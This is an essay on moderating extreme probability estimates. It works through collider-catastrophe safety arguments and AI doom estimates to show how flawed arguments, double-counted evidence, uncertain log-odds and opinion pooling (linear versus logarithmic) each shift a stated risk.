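Ord and colleagues tested their method on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry was strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and a colleague put the chance of a dangerous strangelet at less than 2 in a billion per year at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times their bound.

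Many of the safety arguments relied on cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a gap in this reasoning in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a long history of survival even if most planets perished. Tegmark and Bostrom argued instead that if such disasters were common, most civilizations would have arisen earlier than ours. They used the Earth's late formation to derive a limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years, and from that a limit of one in a trillion per year for colliders.

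The replacement also drew an objection. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) called it a "fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the date of the Earth's formation gives no information about the rate. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They now use the date only to limit the rate of vacuum decay, a collapse of space that could wipe out a region before its planets formed. For other disasters, they rely on the survival of other planets and old stars.

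Kent had already found a subtler mistake in the RHIC assessment, which had used the survival of the Moon to argue that a one in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth was a comfortable margin. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), Kent checks this reasoning under the most cautious assumptions. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the probability at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number would be about one, and the Moon would have survived with probability e^−1, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high risk at RHIC, but not a risk of one in 10,000.

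*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, traces how physicists' reassurances about black holes changed for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. After a leading theorist questioned that effect in 2004, CERN commissioned new work, and in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a much longer analysis.

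Ord and colleagues thought this last analysis much better than its predecessors because it contained three arguments in sequence. The first was that black holes should evaporate on several different theories. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. The third was that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

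Even so, Ord and colleagues judged the safety case incomplete. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment.

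Johnson applies error rates of one in 10 and one in 100 to the LHC's safety case, and adds that a mistake in it would not mean the collider was dangerous. The record from 1999 to 2008 is good evidence about w, since physicists had to abandon or repair several arguments they had trusted, but it is much weaker evidence about a.

The LHC's later history does not settle the matter either. CERN switched the collider off for an upgrade in June 2026, almost 18 years after its first beams. Those years were nearly certain to pass without a catastrophe whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, so the outcome can hardly favour one figure over the other. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described also weakens this evidence. Johnson notes that in one of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios, a black hole would take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

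### Why the same correction matters at 0.001% and not at 10%

Ord and colleagues recommend their method mainly for very small probabilities. They say that allowing for a flaw in the argument might raise a risk from 0.001% to 0.002%, or from 10% to 10.001%. Both increases are 0.001 percentage points, but the first doubles the risk, while the second raises it by only one part in 10,000.

Their remark simplifies the formula slightly, because any weight given to the anchor is taken from the original estimate. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand and the risk given a flaw (the anchor) is 1%, an estimate of 0.001% becomes 0.002%, as they say, but an estimate of 10% falls to 9.991%, since the anchor is below 10%. On the log-odds scale, the first estimate moves by one bit and the second by less than two thousandths of a bit, so the linear rule changes extreme estimates a lot and moderate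 ones very little.

Ord and colleagues note that the effect is symmetric for very high estimates. An argument that implies a 99.999% chance of catastrophe leaves a 0.001% chance of survival. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of survival given a flaw is 90%, the overall chance of survival rises to 0.091%, about 90 times as high.

Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% chance of doom from AI. The table shows the moderated estimate for several values of w and a.

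| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% | Risk if flawed: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 69.6% | 72.3% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 74.5% |

Going from 99% to 90% therefore requires only about a one in ten chance that the argument fails, if the risk would then be 10%. Under the same assumption, someone who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of failing should go down to 54.5%. Arguments about AI doom contain little arithmetic, so most of their chance of failure comes from errors in the theory or the model. Error rates from hospitals and journals are a poor guide to the chance of such errors, and are more likely to be too low than too high.

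The formula also shows what someone has to believe to keep an extreme estimate. Even if doom is certain when the argument is sound, an overall estimate of 99.99%, such as Yampolskiy's, requires w × (1 − a) to be at most one in 10,000. If the anchor, a, is 10%, the chance of a flaw, w, can be at most one in 9,000. If w is 0.1%, which Ord and colleagues take as a minimum for scientific papers, the risk given a flaw must be at least 90%. A pessimist might defend that figure by citing other arguments for doom that would still hold if this one failed. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% requires w × a to be below one in 10,000, for example a 1% chance of a flaw and a risk below 1% if there is one.

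The pessimist and the optimist need not use the same anchor. The pessimist's anchor should be the probability of catastrophe if the argument for doom fails, and the optimist's should be the probability if the argument for safety fails. The second probability could well be higher, but using 10% for both assumes that they are equal.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point for a general audience in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines that an election model from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gives the incumbent a chance of winning of more than 999,999,999 in a billion, and that the reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander's own confidence would be much lower, because political scientists get confused, programs have bugs, and a staff member could publish the numbers next to the wrong names.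 Each of these happens more often than once in a billion times. He calls the model's figure the internal level of confidence, and the figure a reader should adopt the external level.

Alexander takes 50% as the incumbent's chance of winning before anyone consults the model. With a 1% chance that the model is worthless, the external probability is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.5%. The challenger's chance rises from one in a billion to one in 200. In a footnote, Alexander concedes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time, and using 90% instead of 50% gives 99.9%.

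His example also shows that the anchor depends on the kind of flaw. If a bug made the output meaningless, the reader should return to 50% or 90%. But if someone switched the names, the incumbent is almost certain to lose and the anchor is close to zero. A 1% chance of that mistake would bring the external probability down to 99%.

Alexander's real examples include commenters who used the cosmic-ray argument to put the chance that the LHC would destroy the world at figures such as one in 10^25. He replies that an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce a probability by a factor of at most 100. This follows from the formula when the anchor is the probability one held before hearing the argument, because the result is then at least a hundredth of the anchor. The cosmic-ray argument did have a gap, since black holes made by cosmic rays might pass through the Earth too fast to do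 harm, while slower ones from a collider might stay. He also quotes a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 that God created the first cell. Alexander says the arithmetic may have been right, but it described the random assembly of a cell, which is not how biologists think life began.

### When nobody knows the risk after a flaw

The anchor, the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is the hardest number to supply, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC people had very little idea what it was. In their first example, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. If the risk given a flaw rises from one in a million to one in ten, the final estimate rises from 2 in a billion to one in 10,000, which is 50,000 times higher. The example report's own figure barely affects the final estimate over most of that range.

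They reply that a crude value is still useful, because the true probability is at least w × a. One can work backwards, as they did for the LHC, to find how small the anchor would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the risk is negligible, but it does not produce an estimate. The formula is therefore more useful for discrediting a very small probability than for calculating a better one.

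Not knowing the anchor does less harm at the top of the scale, at least in percentage points. If an argument for 99% has a 10% chance of being flawed, the result lies between 89.1% and 99.1% whatever the anchor is.

A related worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel in the decision. This answer would not help a company that builds advanced AI unless the company could show that not building the AI carried the same risk.

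### When a flaw could make the estimate too high or too low

The scientists behind the one-in-a-billion figure might have made a mistake that hides an even smaller risk, rather than a larger one. Ord and colleagues accept this as an objection to using their method on arbitrary estimates, but not on extreme ones, because almost any risk given a flaw will be higher than one in a billion. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the estimate would fall by only a thousandth if the risk given a flaw were zero, but would rise a thousandfold if that risk were one in a thousand.

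Alexander gives a different answer, based on how the estimate became extreme. An election estimate needs strong information to move far from 50%, and doubt about that information reduces how far the estimate should move. He imagines an insane person who reports that an angel has put the incumbent's chances at 999,999,999 in a billion. Nobody would accept that number just because it seemed as likely to be too low as too high.

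A small probability is suspect only when it is far below what one would believe without the argument. If a billion people play a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and Alexander sees no need to raise it in case he has misunderstood the lottery. Someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. The anchor therefore equals the original estimate, and the linear rule changes nothing.

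A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post by the blogger komponisto, applies the same formula to someone deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket. The commenter thinks that a wrong calculation isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion, and usually just leaves the buyer with the prior belief that lotteries are a bad bet.

For human extinction, the two sides disagree about that prior, a, so the formula cannot settle their dispute. An optimist may think of AI doom as one of many strange scenarios, each as unlikely as a particular lottery ticket winning. A pessimist may think that creating something more capable than humans is dangerous unless there is a good argument that it is safe.

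### When every correction might need another

The linear rule should be applied only once, because w already stands for the chance of any serious flaw in the argument, including flaws that nobody has thought of. Doubt about an argument also applies to the doubt itself, but this does not justify moderating repeatedly. With w and the anchor both at 10%, applying the rule ten times would turn 99% into 41%.

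Doubt about the correction lowers the estimate. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that their own method is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. That is still 100 times the figure in the report, though a tenth of the corrected one.

Komponisto objects to treating past errors as a reason to lower confidence. On this view, the chance that a model is wrong is a claim like any other and needs its own reasons. Scientists now know why Kelvin was wrong and can avoid his mistake, so his failure is weak evidence against a calculation made today. This is a fair criticism of a weight chosen without evidence, but it is weaker where the failures are recent and concern the same question, as with colliders. The history of the collider debate suggests that fixing known errors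 does not always bring the chance of a new one close to zero.

A second argument can lower the final estimate more effectively. Suppose two arguments each imply a risk of one in a billion, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only one time in a million. If the risk is one in a thousand when both fail, the final estimate is 2 in a billion, compared with one in a million for a single argument. Physicists have continued to work this way. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black-hole analysis for a more powerful proposed collider and added natural sources of black holes that earlier work had not considered.

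The gain depends heavily on the two arguments being independent. If one in ten of the flaws in the first argument would also ruin the second, both fail one time in 10,000, and the estimate goes back up to about one in 10 million. Arguments by the same people, or from the same theory, are likely to share flaws. To reduce the chance of shared flaws, Ord and colleagues recommend that different teams repeat the calculations, and that one group try to demonstrate the risk while another assesses it objectively.

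A second argument helps a pessimist in the same way. One argument for 99%, with a 10% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk of catastrophe if the argument fails, gave 90.1%. Two independent arguments of that quality, either of which would be enough alone, give 98.1%. The figure falls to about 95% if half of the flaws in the first would also make the second fail, for example because both assume that AI systems will pursue goals of their own.

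## Overcounted evidence and uncertain log-odds

A broadly sound argument can still lead to the wrong probability if its author gave the evidence too much weight or did not know how much weight to give it. If the author counted overlapping evidence as independent, the log-odds rule is the right correction. If the author is unsure what the right log-odds are, the correction is an average that does not exactly match either the log-odds rule or the probability rule.

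### Evidence counted more than once

Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses the example to warn about its own method, which treats indicators of consciousness as independent. It adds that two newspapers relying on the same wire service report provide more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two newspapers that investigated separately.

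Log likelihood ratios can be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. In an example from Yudkowsky, about one blood donor in 100,000 has HIV, and a screening test is 500 times as likely to be positive for an infected donor as for an uninfected one. After a positive result, the odds of infection are 500:100,000, or 1:200, a probability of 0.5%. If a second test is also positive and the two results are independent, the odds rise by another factor of 500 to 2.5:1, or 71%. But if any false positive comes from something in the donor's blood that would produce the same result every time, the second positive adds no evidence, and the probability is still 0.5%.

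Naive Bayes classifiers, which sort documents by treating each word as a separate piece of evidence, have this problem. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, found that their probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, because new words do not always bring new information. He tried to correct this with a formula that slows the approach to 0 or 1.

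### Deriving the log-odds rule

Write L(prior) for the log-odds before any evidence and S for the sum of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. Someone who treats all the evidence as independent arrives at

L(p) = L(prior) + S.

If the evidence is really worth only a share g of that sum, the correct result is

L(new p) = L(prior) + gS.

By the first equation, S equals L(p) − L(prior). Putting this into the second gives

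L(new p) = L(prior) + g × (L(p) − L(prior)).

This is the log-odds rule with the prior as its anchor. In the HIV example, the two results together provide only as much evidence as one, so g is 1/2. Halving the distance in log-odds between 71% and the prior of one in 100,000 gives 0.5%, the correct answer. Using even odds as the anchor instead would give 61%.

The prior matters just as much for estimates of catastrophe. Suppose a pessimist started at 1% and now says 99%. The log-odds went from −6.63 to +6.63 bits, so the pessimist has counted 13.26 bits of evidence. If half of that is repetition, the remaining 6.63 bits only raise the log-odds to zero, and the estimate falls to 50%. An optimist who also started at 1% and now says 0.01% has counted 6.66 bits of evidence for safety. If half of that is repetition, the estimate rises to 0.10%.

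| Prior | 99% becomes (g = 0.5) | 0.01% becomes (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 76.8% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.99% |

Two people who both say 99% may therefore need very different corrections. The one with the lower prior needed more evidence to reach 99%, so their estimate should fall further if half of that evidence turns out to be repetition. An optimist whose 0.01% is simply a prior has not counted any evidence twice and should not change the estimate.

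### How much overlapping evidence is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the precision and value of information from dependent sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on their precision is often remarkably low. If the sources have normally distributed errors with the same variance, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then k sources are worth

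k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In this case the slope g is exactly 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Five arguments with a correlation of 0.25 have a slope of 1/2, and so do eleven arguments with a correlation of only 0.1.

Suppose a person starts with a 1% probability of doom and hears 13 arguments, each of which would double the odds. If the arguments are independent, they raise the probability to 98.8%. If their correlation is 0.2, they count as only 3.8 independent arguments and raise it to 12.5%. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case, so no number of further arguments of the same strength and correlation could raise the probability above 24.4%.

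Multiplying the log-odds by a single slope may not correct for overcounting even in a simple problem. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, constructed cases in which two sources each give three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report has a 65% chance of being correct, but reports from the same source can share mistakes. If all three reports from a source agree, they are worth 3 independent reports when the correlation is 0, 1.70 when it is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6 and 1 when they are copies. If two reports say yes and one says no, they are worth exactly one report at every correlation below 1. Subtracting the no from the two yeses gives the same answer, so this evidence needs no discount. Overcounting therefore distorts beliefs more when the evidence all points one way than when it is mixed, even if the overlap is the same.

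### Who overcounts, and who does not

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many participants double-counted overlapping signals, so their beliefs moved too far. On a scale where 0 means allowing for the overlap correctly and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 in the main experiment, 0.65 when higher stakes nearly doubled average earnings, and 0 in a simpler version of the task.

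Participants also differed widely, which makes it hard to recommend one slope to everybody. Shao and colleagues observed the same problem in AI models. They gave four models all the information needed to calculate the right probability, then tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had weighed the reports almost perfectly without the instruction. When the reports were independent, it made these models discard good evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had counted three copies of a report as nearly three separate reports, so the instruction improved its answers for copies, but it also made them worse for independent reports.

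Telling everyone to moderate has the same weakness. People who already allow for overlap will discount the same evidence twice, and some people give evidence too little weight already. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) cites a review by Benjamin, which found that errors in updating generally take two forms: conservatism, in which people react too little to new information, so the correct slope is above 1, and base-rate neglect, in which they give the prior too little weight.

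Base-rate neglect makes beliefs swing too far, as overcounting does, but it needs a different correction. Suppose a pessimist at 99% and an optimist at 0.01% both started with a prior of 1% but used only half of its log-odds. Each should subtract the missing 3.3 bits. This would move the pessimist to 90.9% and the optimist to 0.001%, which is more extreme than before.

### Tempered likelihoods

Statisticians use a version of the log-odds rule when they suspect that their model is wrong. The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, describe the method, which raises the likelihood to a power, usually below 1, before applying Bayes' rule. The result is a power posterior, or tempered posterior. For two hypotheses that each assign a definite probability to the data,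 this means

new odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^g,

which is the log-odds rule with the prior as its anchor.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, gave a reason for using such a power. An ordinary update assumes that the data came from the model exactly as recorded. Miller and Dunson assume only that the data are close to what the model would have produced. The resulting update is approximately a power posterior with

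g = 1 / (1 + n/m),

where n is the number of observations and m is roughly the largest sample in which the model's flaws would be hard to notice.

One example is a test of whether two outcomes, like heads and tails, are equally likely when errors in the data might shift the observed frequency by about 2 percentage points. That tolerance makes m equal to 1,250, so 100 observations count as 93, 10,000 count as 1,111, and no sample can count as more than 1,250. If the true frequency is 50% but errors make it look like 51%, an ordinary analysis with enough data rules out 50%, while the tempered analysis still favours it. If the observed frequency is 56%, which is too far from 50% for such errors to explain, the tempered analysis also rejects 50%.

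The slope therefore has to shrink as evidence accumulates, as it does for correlated sources. A flaw that affects every observation does not average out. Someone who has read a hundred essays on AI risk should discount them more heavily than someone who has read five, if all the essays rely on the same assumptions.

Choosing the power is still an open problem. *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017) warns that too high a power understates the remaining uncertainty and too low a power overstates it. Ray and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the power from the data in a simple regression problem. When the model left out a relevant variable, two methods gave a roughly constant power as the sample grew, and two others gave a power that moved toward zero. Some methods can select an infinite power, which means ignoring the prior. All of these methods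 need data to test predictions on, so for p(doom) the slope has to come from a judgment about overlap or from people's track records on other questions.

### Averaging over uncertain log-odds

Suppose the optimist with a prior of 1% does not know whether the right slope is 0.25 or 0.75. A slope of 0.25 would turn 0.01% into 0.32%, and a slope of 0.75 would turn it into 0.03%. If both slopes are equally likely, the optimist should use the average of the two results, about 0.17%. Using the average slope of 0.5 gives only 0.10%.

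We have to average on the probability scale because expected loss is proportional to probability. If a disaster would kill a million people, and its probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths in one case and 100,000 in the other. The average is 50,500 deaths, which corresponds to a probability of 5.05%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a probability of 1.04%, which would understate the expected loss by a factor of almost five.

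More generally, a person can be unsure what figure they would reach if they weighed all their evidence correctly. Suppose the right log-odds have a normal distribution centred on the stated estimate, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten in the odds. For an estimate of 99%, there is about a two-thirds chance that the right figure is between 90.8% and 99.9%. For an estimate of 0.01%, the same range runs from 0.001% to 0.1%. Averaged over the whole distribution, the probability is 94.2% in the first case and 0.13% in the second.

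| Standard deviation in odds | Average for an estimate of 99% | Average for an estimate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 0.010% |
| Factor of 3 | 98.3% | 0.018% |
| Factor of 10 | 94.2% | 0.13% |
| Factor of 100 | 82.4% | 3.1% |

### Why the average moves toward 50%

If the odds are ten times higher than 99:1, the probability rises from 99% to 99.9%. If they are ten times lower, it falls to 90.8%. The average of those two figures is 95.4%, which is below 99% because the fall is much larger than the rise. For an estimate of 0.01%, the same two changes in the odds give 0.1% and 0.001%, which average 0.05%.

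This is an example of Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends downward, the average of its values is lower than its value at the average point. The curve that converts log-odds to probability bends downward above 50% and upward below it. A normal distribution covers both parts, but any two log-odds equally far above and below the estimate still have an average probability closer to 50% than the estimate is. Averaging over any symmetric distribution therefore moves the probability toward 50%, unless the estimate is already 50%.

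The size of the pull depends on the shape of the distribution, especially for small risks. The two equally likely steps and the normal distribution both have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, but the steps give an average of 0.05% and the normal distribution gives 0.13%. More than half of that 0.13% comes from the 2.3% chance that the right figure is above 1%. To calculate the pull, a person would need to know how likely their largest errors are, and they have probably had little opportunity to observe them.

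Guessing a single likelihood ratio raises the same difficulty. The blog post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* criticizes an analysis of the origins of COVID-19 by the group Rootclaim. Rootclaim guessed that a laboratory leak would have a 10% chance of producing a certain feature of the virus, and counted that feature as 20 to 1 evidence for a leak. The post objects that the true chance could be 0.1%. But if both figures are equally likely, the average is 5.05%, and the evidence is still worth about 10 to 1. The objection is stronger if 10% was the highest plausible figure, because the average might then be far below 10%.

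### The standard approximation and its failure in the tail

The average of a normal distribution converted from log-odds to probability, known as the logistic-normal average, has no simple exact formula. The usual approximation replaces the conversion curve with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, for which the average is easy to calculate. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the two curves are matched by giving them the same slope at 50%. Converting back, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) does, gives

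average ≈ s(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)),

where μ is the estimate in natural log-odds, σ is the standard deviation, and s converts log-odds to a probability. For a factor of ten, σ is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, and the square root is 1.76.

The approximation divides every estimate's log-odds by the same number, so it is a log-odds rule with an anchor of 50% and, in this case, a slope of 0.57. It is accurate near the middle of the scale but fails for very small probabilities.

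| Estimate | Average, calculated numerically | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.3% | 22.2% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.52% |
| One in a million | 0.0014% | 0.038% |

The approximation is four times too high for an estimate of 0.01% and 27 times too high for one in a million. Because very small probabilities nearly equal their odds, averaging over normally distributed log-odds multiplies such an estimate by roughly e^(σ²/2), which is about 14 here. This is a fixed shift of 3.8 bits, whereas the approximation removes a fixed share of the log-odds, so its shift grows as the estimate gets smaller.

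*Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (Daunizeau, 2017) replaces π/8, about 0.393, with a fitted value of 0.368 and reports an error below 2% over a wide range. For an estimate of 0.01%, that version gives an average of 0.47%, which is only about a third of a percentage point too high but overstates the expected loss by a factor of 3.6. People who use these formulas to classify images may never notice such an error, but for a small risk of extinction, it is safer to calculate the average numerically.

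### Whether the errors are centred on the estimate

The averages above assume that the right log-odds are equally likely to be above or below the stated ones. That may be false even for someone who errs equally often in both directions. If a person's estimates are the right figures plus random errors, the most extreme estimates tend to be those with large errors away from the middle, so the right figures for them are probably less extreme.

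Suppose the right log-odds for a class of questions have a normal distribution with mean M and variance T, and the person's errors have variance V. After the person states an estimate, the right log-odds are centred on

M + [T/(T + V)] × (L(p) − M).

This is the log-odds rule again, with M as the anchor and T/(T + V) as the slope. If the errors vary as much as the right answers do, the slope is 1/2. The person should first shrink the estimate toward M and then average over the remaining uncertainty.

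The blog post on false confidence describes a case in which poor data move a probability away from 50%. Tracking data suggest that two satellites are about to collide. If the data are very imprecise, the calculated probability of a collision falls close to zero, because most paths consistent with the data miss. The post calls it an error to become more confident of safety because the measurements got worse. Commenters replied that space is vast and satellites are few, so someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely. One commenter imagined a control room in which a colleague with no data says 99.9% safe and the people tracking the satellites say 70%.

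The commenters are right about the probability, but not about every decision based on it, because better data could be worth getting. When evidence is very noisy, a person's estimate returns to the prior, which may itself be extreme. Averaging toward 50% is appropriate only for the uncertainty that remains after accounting for the prior.

### Comparing the three kinds of error

The next table applies each correction to the same two estimates. For a flawed argument, the anchor is the risk if the argument fails, and for overcounted evidence it is the prior.

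| Error | Settings | 99% becomes | 0.01% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed argument | 10% chance of a flaw, anchor 1% | 89.2% | 0.11% |
| Flawed argument | 10% chance of a flaw, anchor 10% | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Overcounted evidence | Half the evidence is repetition, anchor 1% | 50.0% | 0.10% |
| Overcounted evidence | Half the evidence is repetition, anchor 10% | 76.8% | 0.33% |
| Uncertain log-odds | Standard deviation of a factor of 10 | 94.2% | 0.13% |

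With an anchor of 1%, all three errors move the optimist's estimate to between 0.10% and 0.13%, and the pessimist's to between 50% and 94%. The optimist's results are close to each other only by coincidence, because of the settings used. For an estimate of one in a million, the flawed argument gives 0.1%, the overcounted evidence 0.01% and the uncertain log-odds 0.0014%.

To correct for a flawed argument, a person has to know how likely the whole argument is to fail and what they would believe if it did. To correct for overcounted evidence, they have to know what probability they started from and how much their reasons depend on each other. They could list the reasons and ask which would remain if a shared assumption turned out to be false. To correct for uncertain log-odds, they need a rough idea of how far a second careful estimate might be from the first, and whether it would be equally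 likely to be higher or lower.

One person can make all three errors. A pessimist at 99% and an optimist at 0.01%, who both started from a prior of 1%, might correct these errors by discounting half of their evidence, averaging over a remaining uncertainty of a factor of ten in the odds, and then allowing a 10% chance that the whole argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The pessimist's estimate would fall to 45%, and the optimist's would rise to 1.0%, back to the prior.

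## Moderating by averaging with people who disagree

Many people moderate an extreme estimate by giving some weight to what others think. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) introduces the problem with the philosopher David Christensen's example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each has a reason to be less confident. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and meets an equally well-informed person who puts it at 10% is in a similar position, but can't check the answer with a calculator.

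Averaging with another person's estimate is moderation with that estimate as the anchor. Averaging the two probabilities is the linear rule, and averaging the two log-odds is the log-odds rule. If both people get equal weight, w and g are both 1/2. Nobody has to invent an anchor, but someone still has to choose the scale.

### Two kinds of average

The arithmetic mean of probabilities is their sum divided by the number of people. The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of n people's odds, which is then converted back to a probability. Averaging their log-odds gives the same result. For 10% and 0.01%, the odds are 1:9 and 1:9,999. Their product is 1:89,991, and its square root is about 1:300, or 0.33%.

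| Estimates | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60% and 70% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 10% and 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.33% |
| 99% and 0.01% | 49.5% | 9.0% |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The first row comes from Elkin and Pettigrew, who imagine three epidemiologists forecasting whether the world will eradicate polio by 2030. The averages nearly agree in that row, but they differ by a factor of 15 in the second. In the third row, the arithmetic mean is almost what it would be if the optimist had said 0%. The geometric mean is closer to the optimist's estimate, because 0.01% is twice as far from even odds as 99% is on the log-odds scale. The averages agree in the last row only because the two estimates are equally far from 50% on opposite sides.

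Unequal weights can widen the gap between the two methods. If an optimist at 0.01% gives a 10% weight to a pessimist at 99%, averaging probabilities raises the optimist's estimate to 9.9%, while averaging log-odds raises it only to 0.04%. If the pessimist gives the optimist the same weight, the pessimist's estimate falls from 99% to 89.1% when averaging probabilities and to 96.1% when averaging log-odds.

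The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness, since one person who says 0% makes the group's answer 0%. If another person says 100%, the mean is undefined. Analysts avoid this by replacing certainties with less extreme probabilities, but the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose nine people say 10% and one says 0%. Changing the 0% to 1% gives a geometric mean of 8.0%, while changing it to one in a billion gives 1.7%. The arithmetic mean is about 9% in both cases.

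### Merging outcomes and sharing evidence

Both averages also work with more than two outcomes. Linear pooling averages people's probabilities for each outcome. For each outcome, logarithmic pooling raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. With two outcomes, this is the geometric mean of odds. Statisticians have studied these two methods more than any others. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work on combining expert opinions.

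Logarithmic pooling, unlike linear pooling, can give a different answer depending on whether people merge outcomes before or after they average. Suppose one person gives 9% to an AI catastrophe, 1% to a nuclear war and 90% to neither, while another gives 1%, 9% and 90%. Both put the combined risk at 10%. Linear pooling gives 5% for each catastrophe, which also adds up to 10%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3.1% for each, or 6.25% in total, which is lower than either person's estimate.

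Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain how this property singles out linear pooling. Suppose the group's probability for an event may depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group must adopt any opinion its members all share. With more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling meets both conditions. It thus prevents whoever writes the list of questions from changing the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. For a single yes-or-no question, the geometric mean of odds also meets both conditions, so the argument favors linear pooling only when people divide a catastrophe into kinds or causes.

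A different advantage of logarithmic pooling is that it is externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, define this as getting the same result whether the group pools its opinions before or after learning new evidence. Suppose the people at 10% and 0.01% both learn something that is ten times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe.

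| Order | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 34.5% | 3.2% |
| Update, then pool | 26.4% | 3.2% |

Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only logarithmic pooling has this property. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and that the weights stay fixed.

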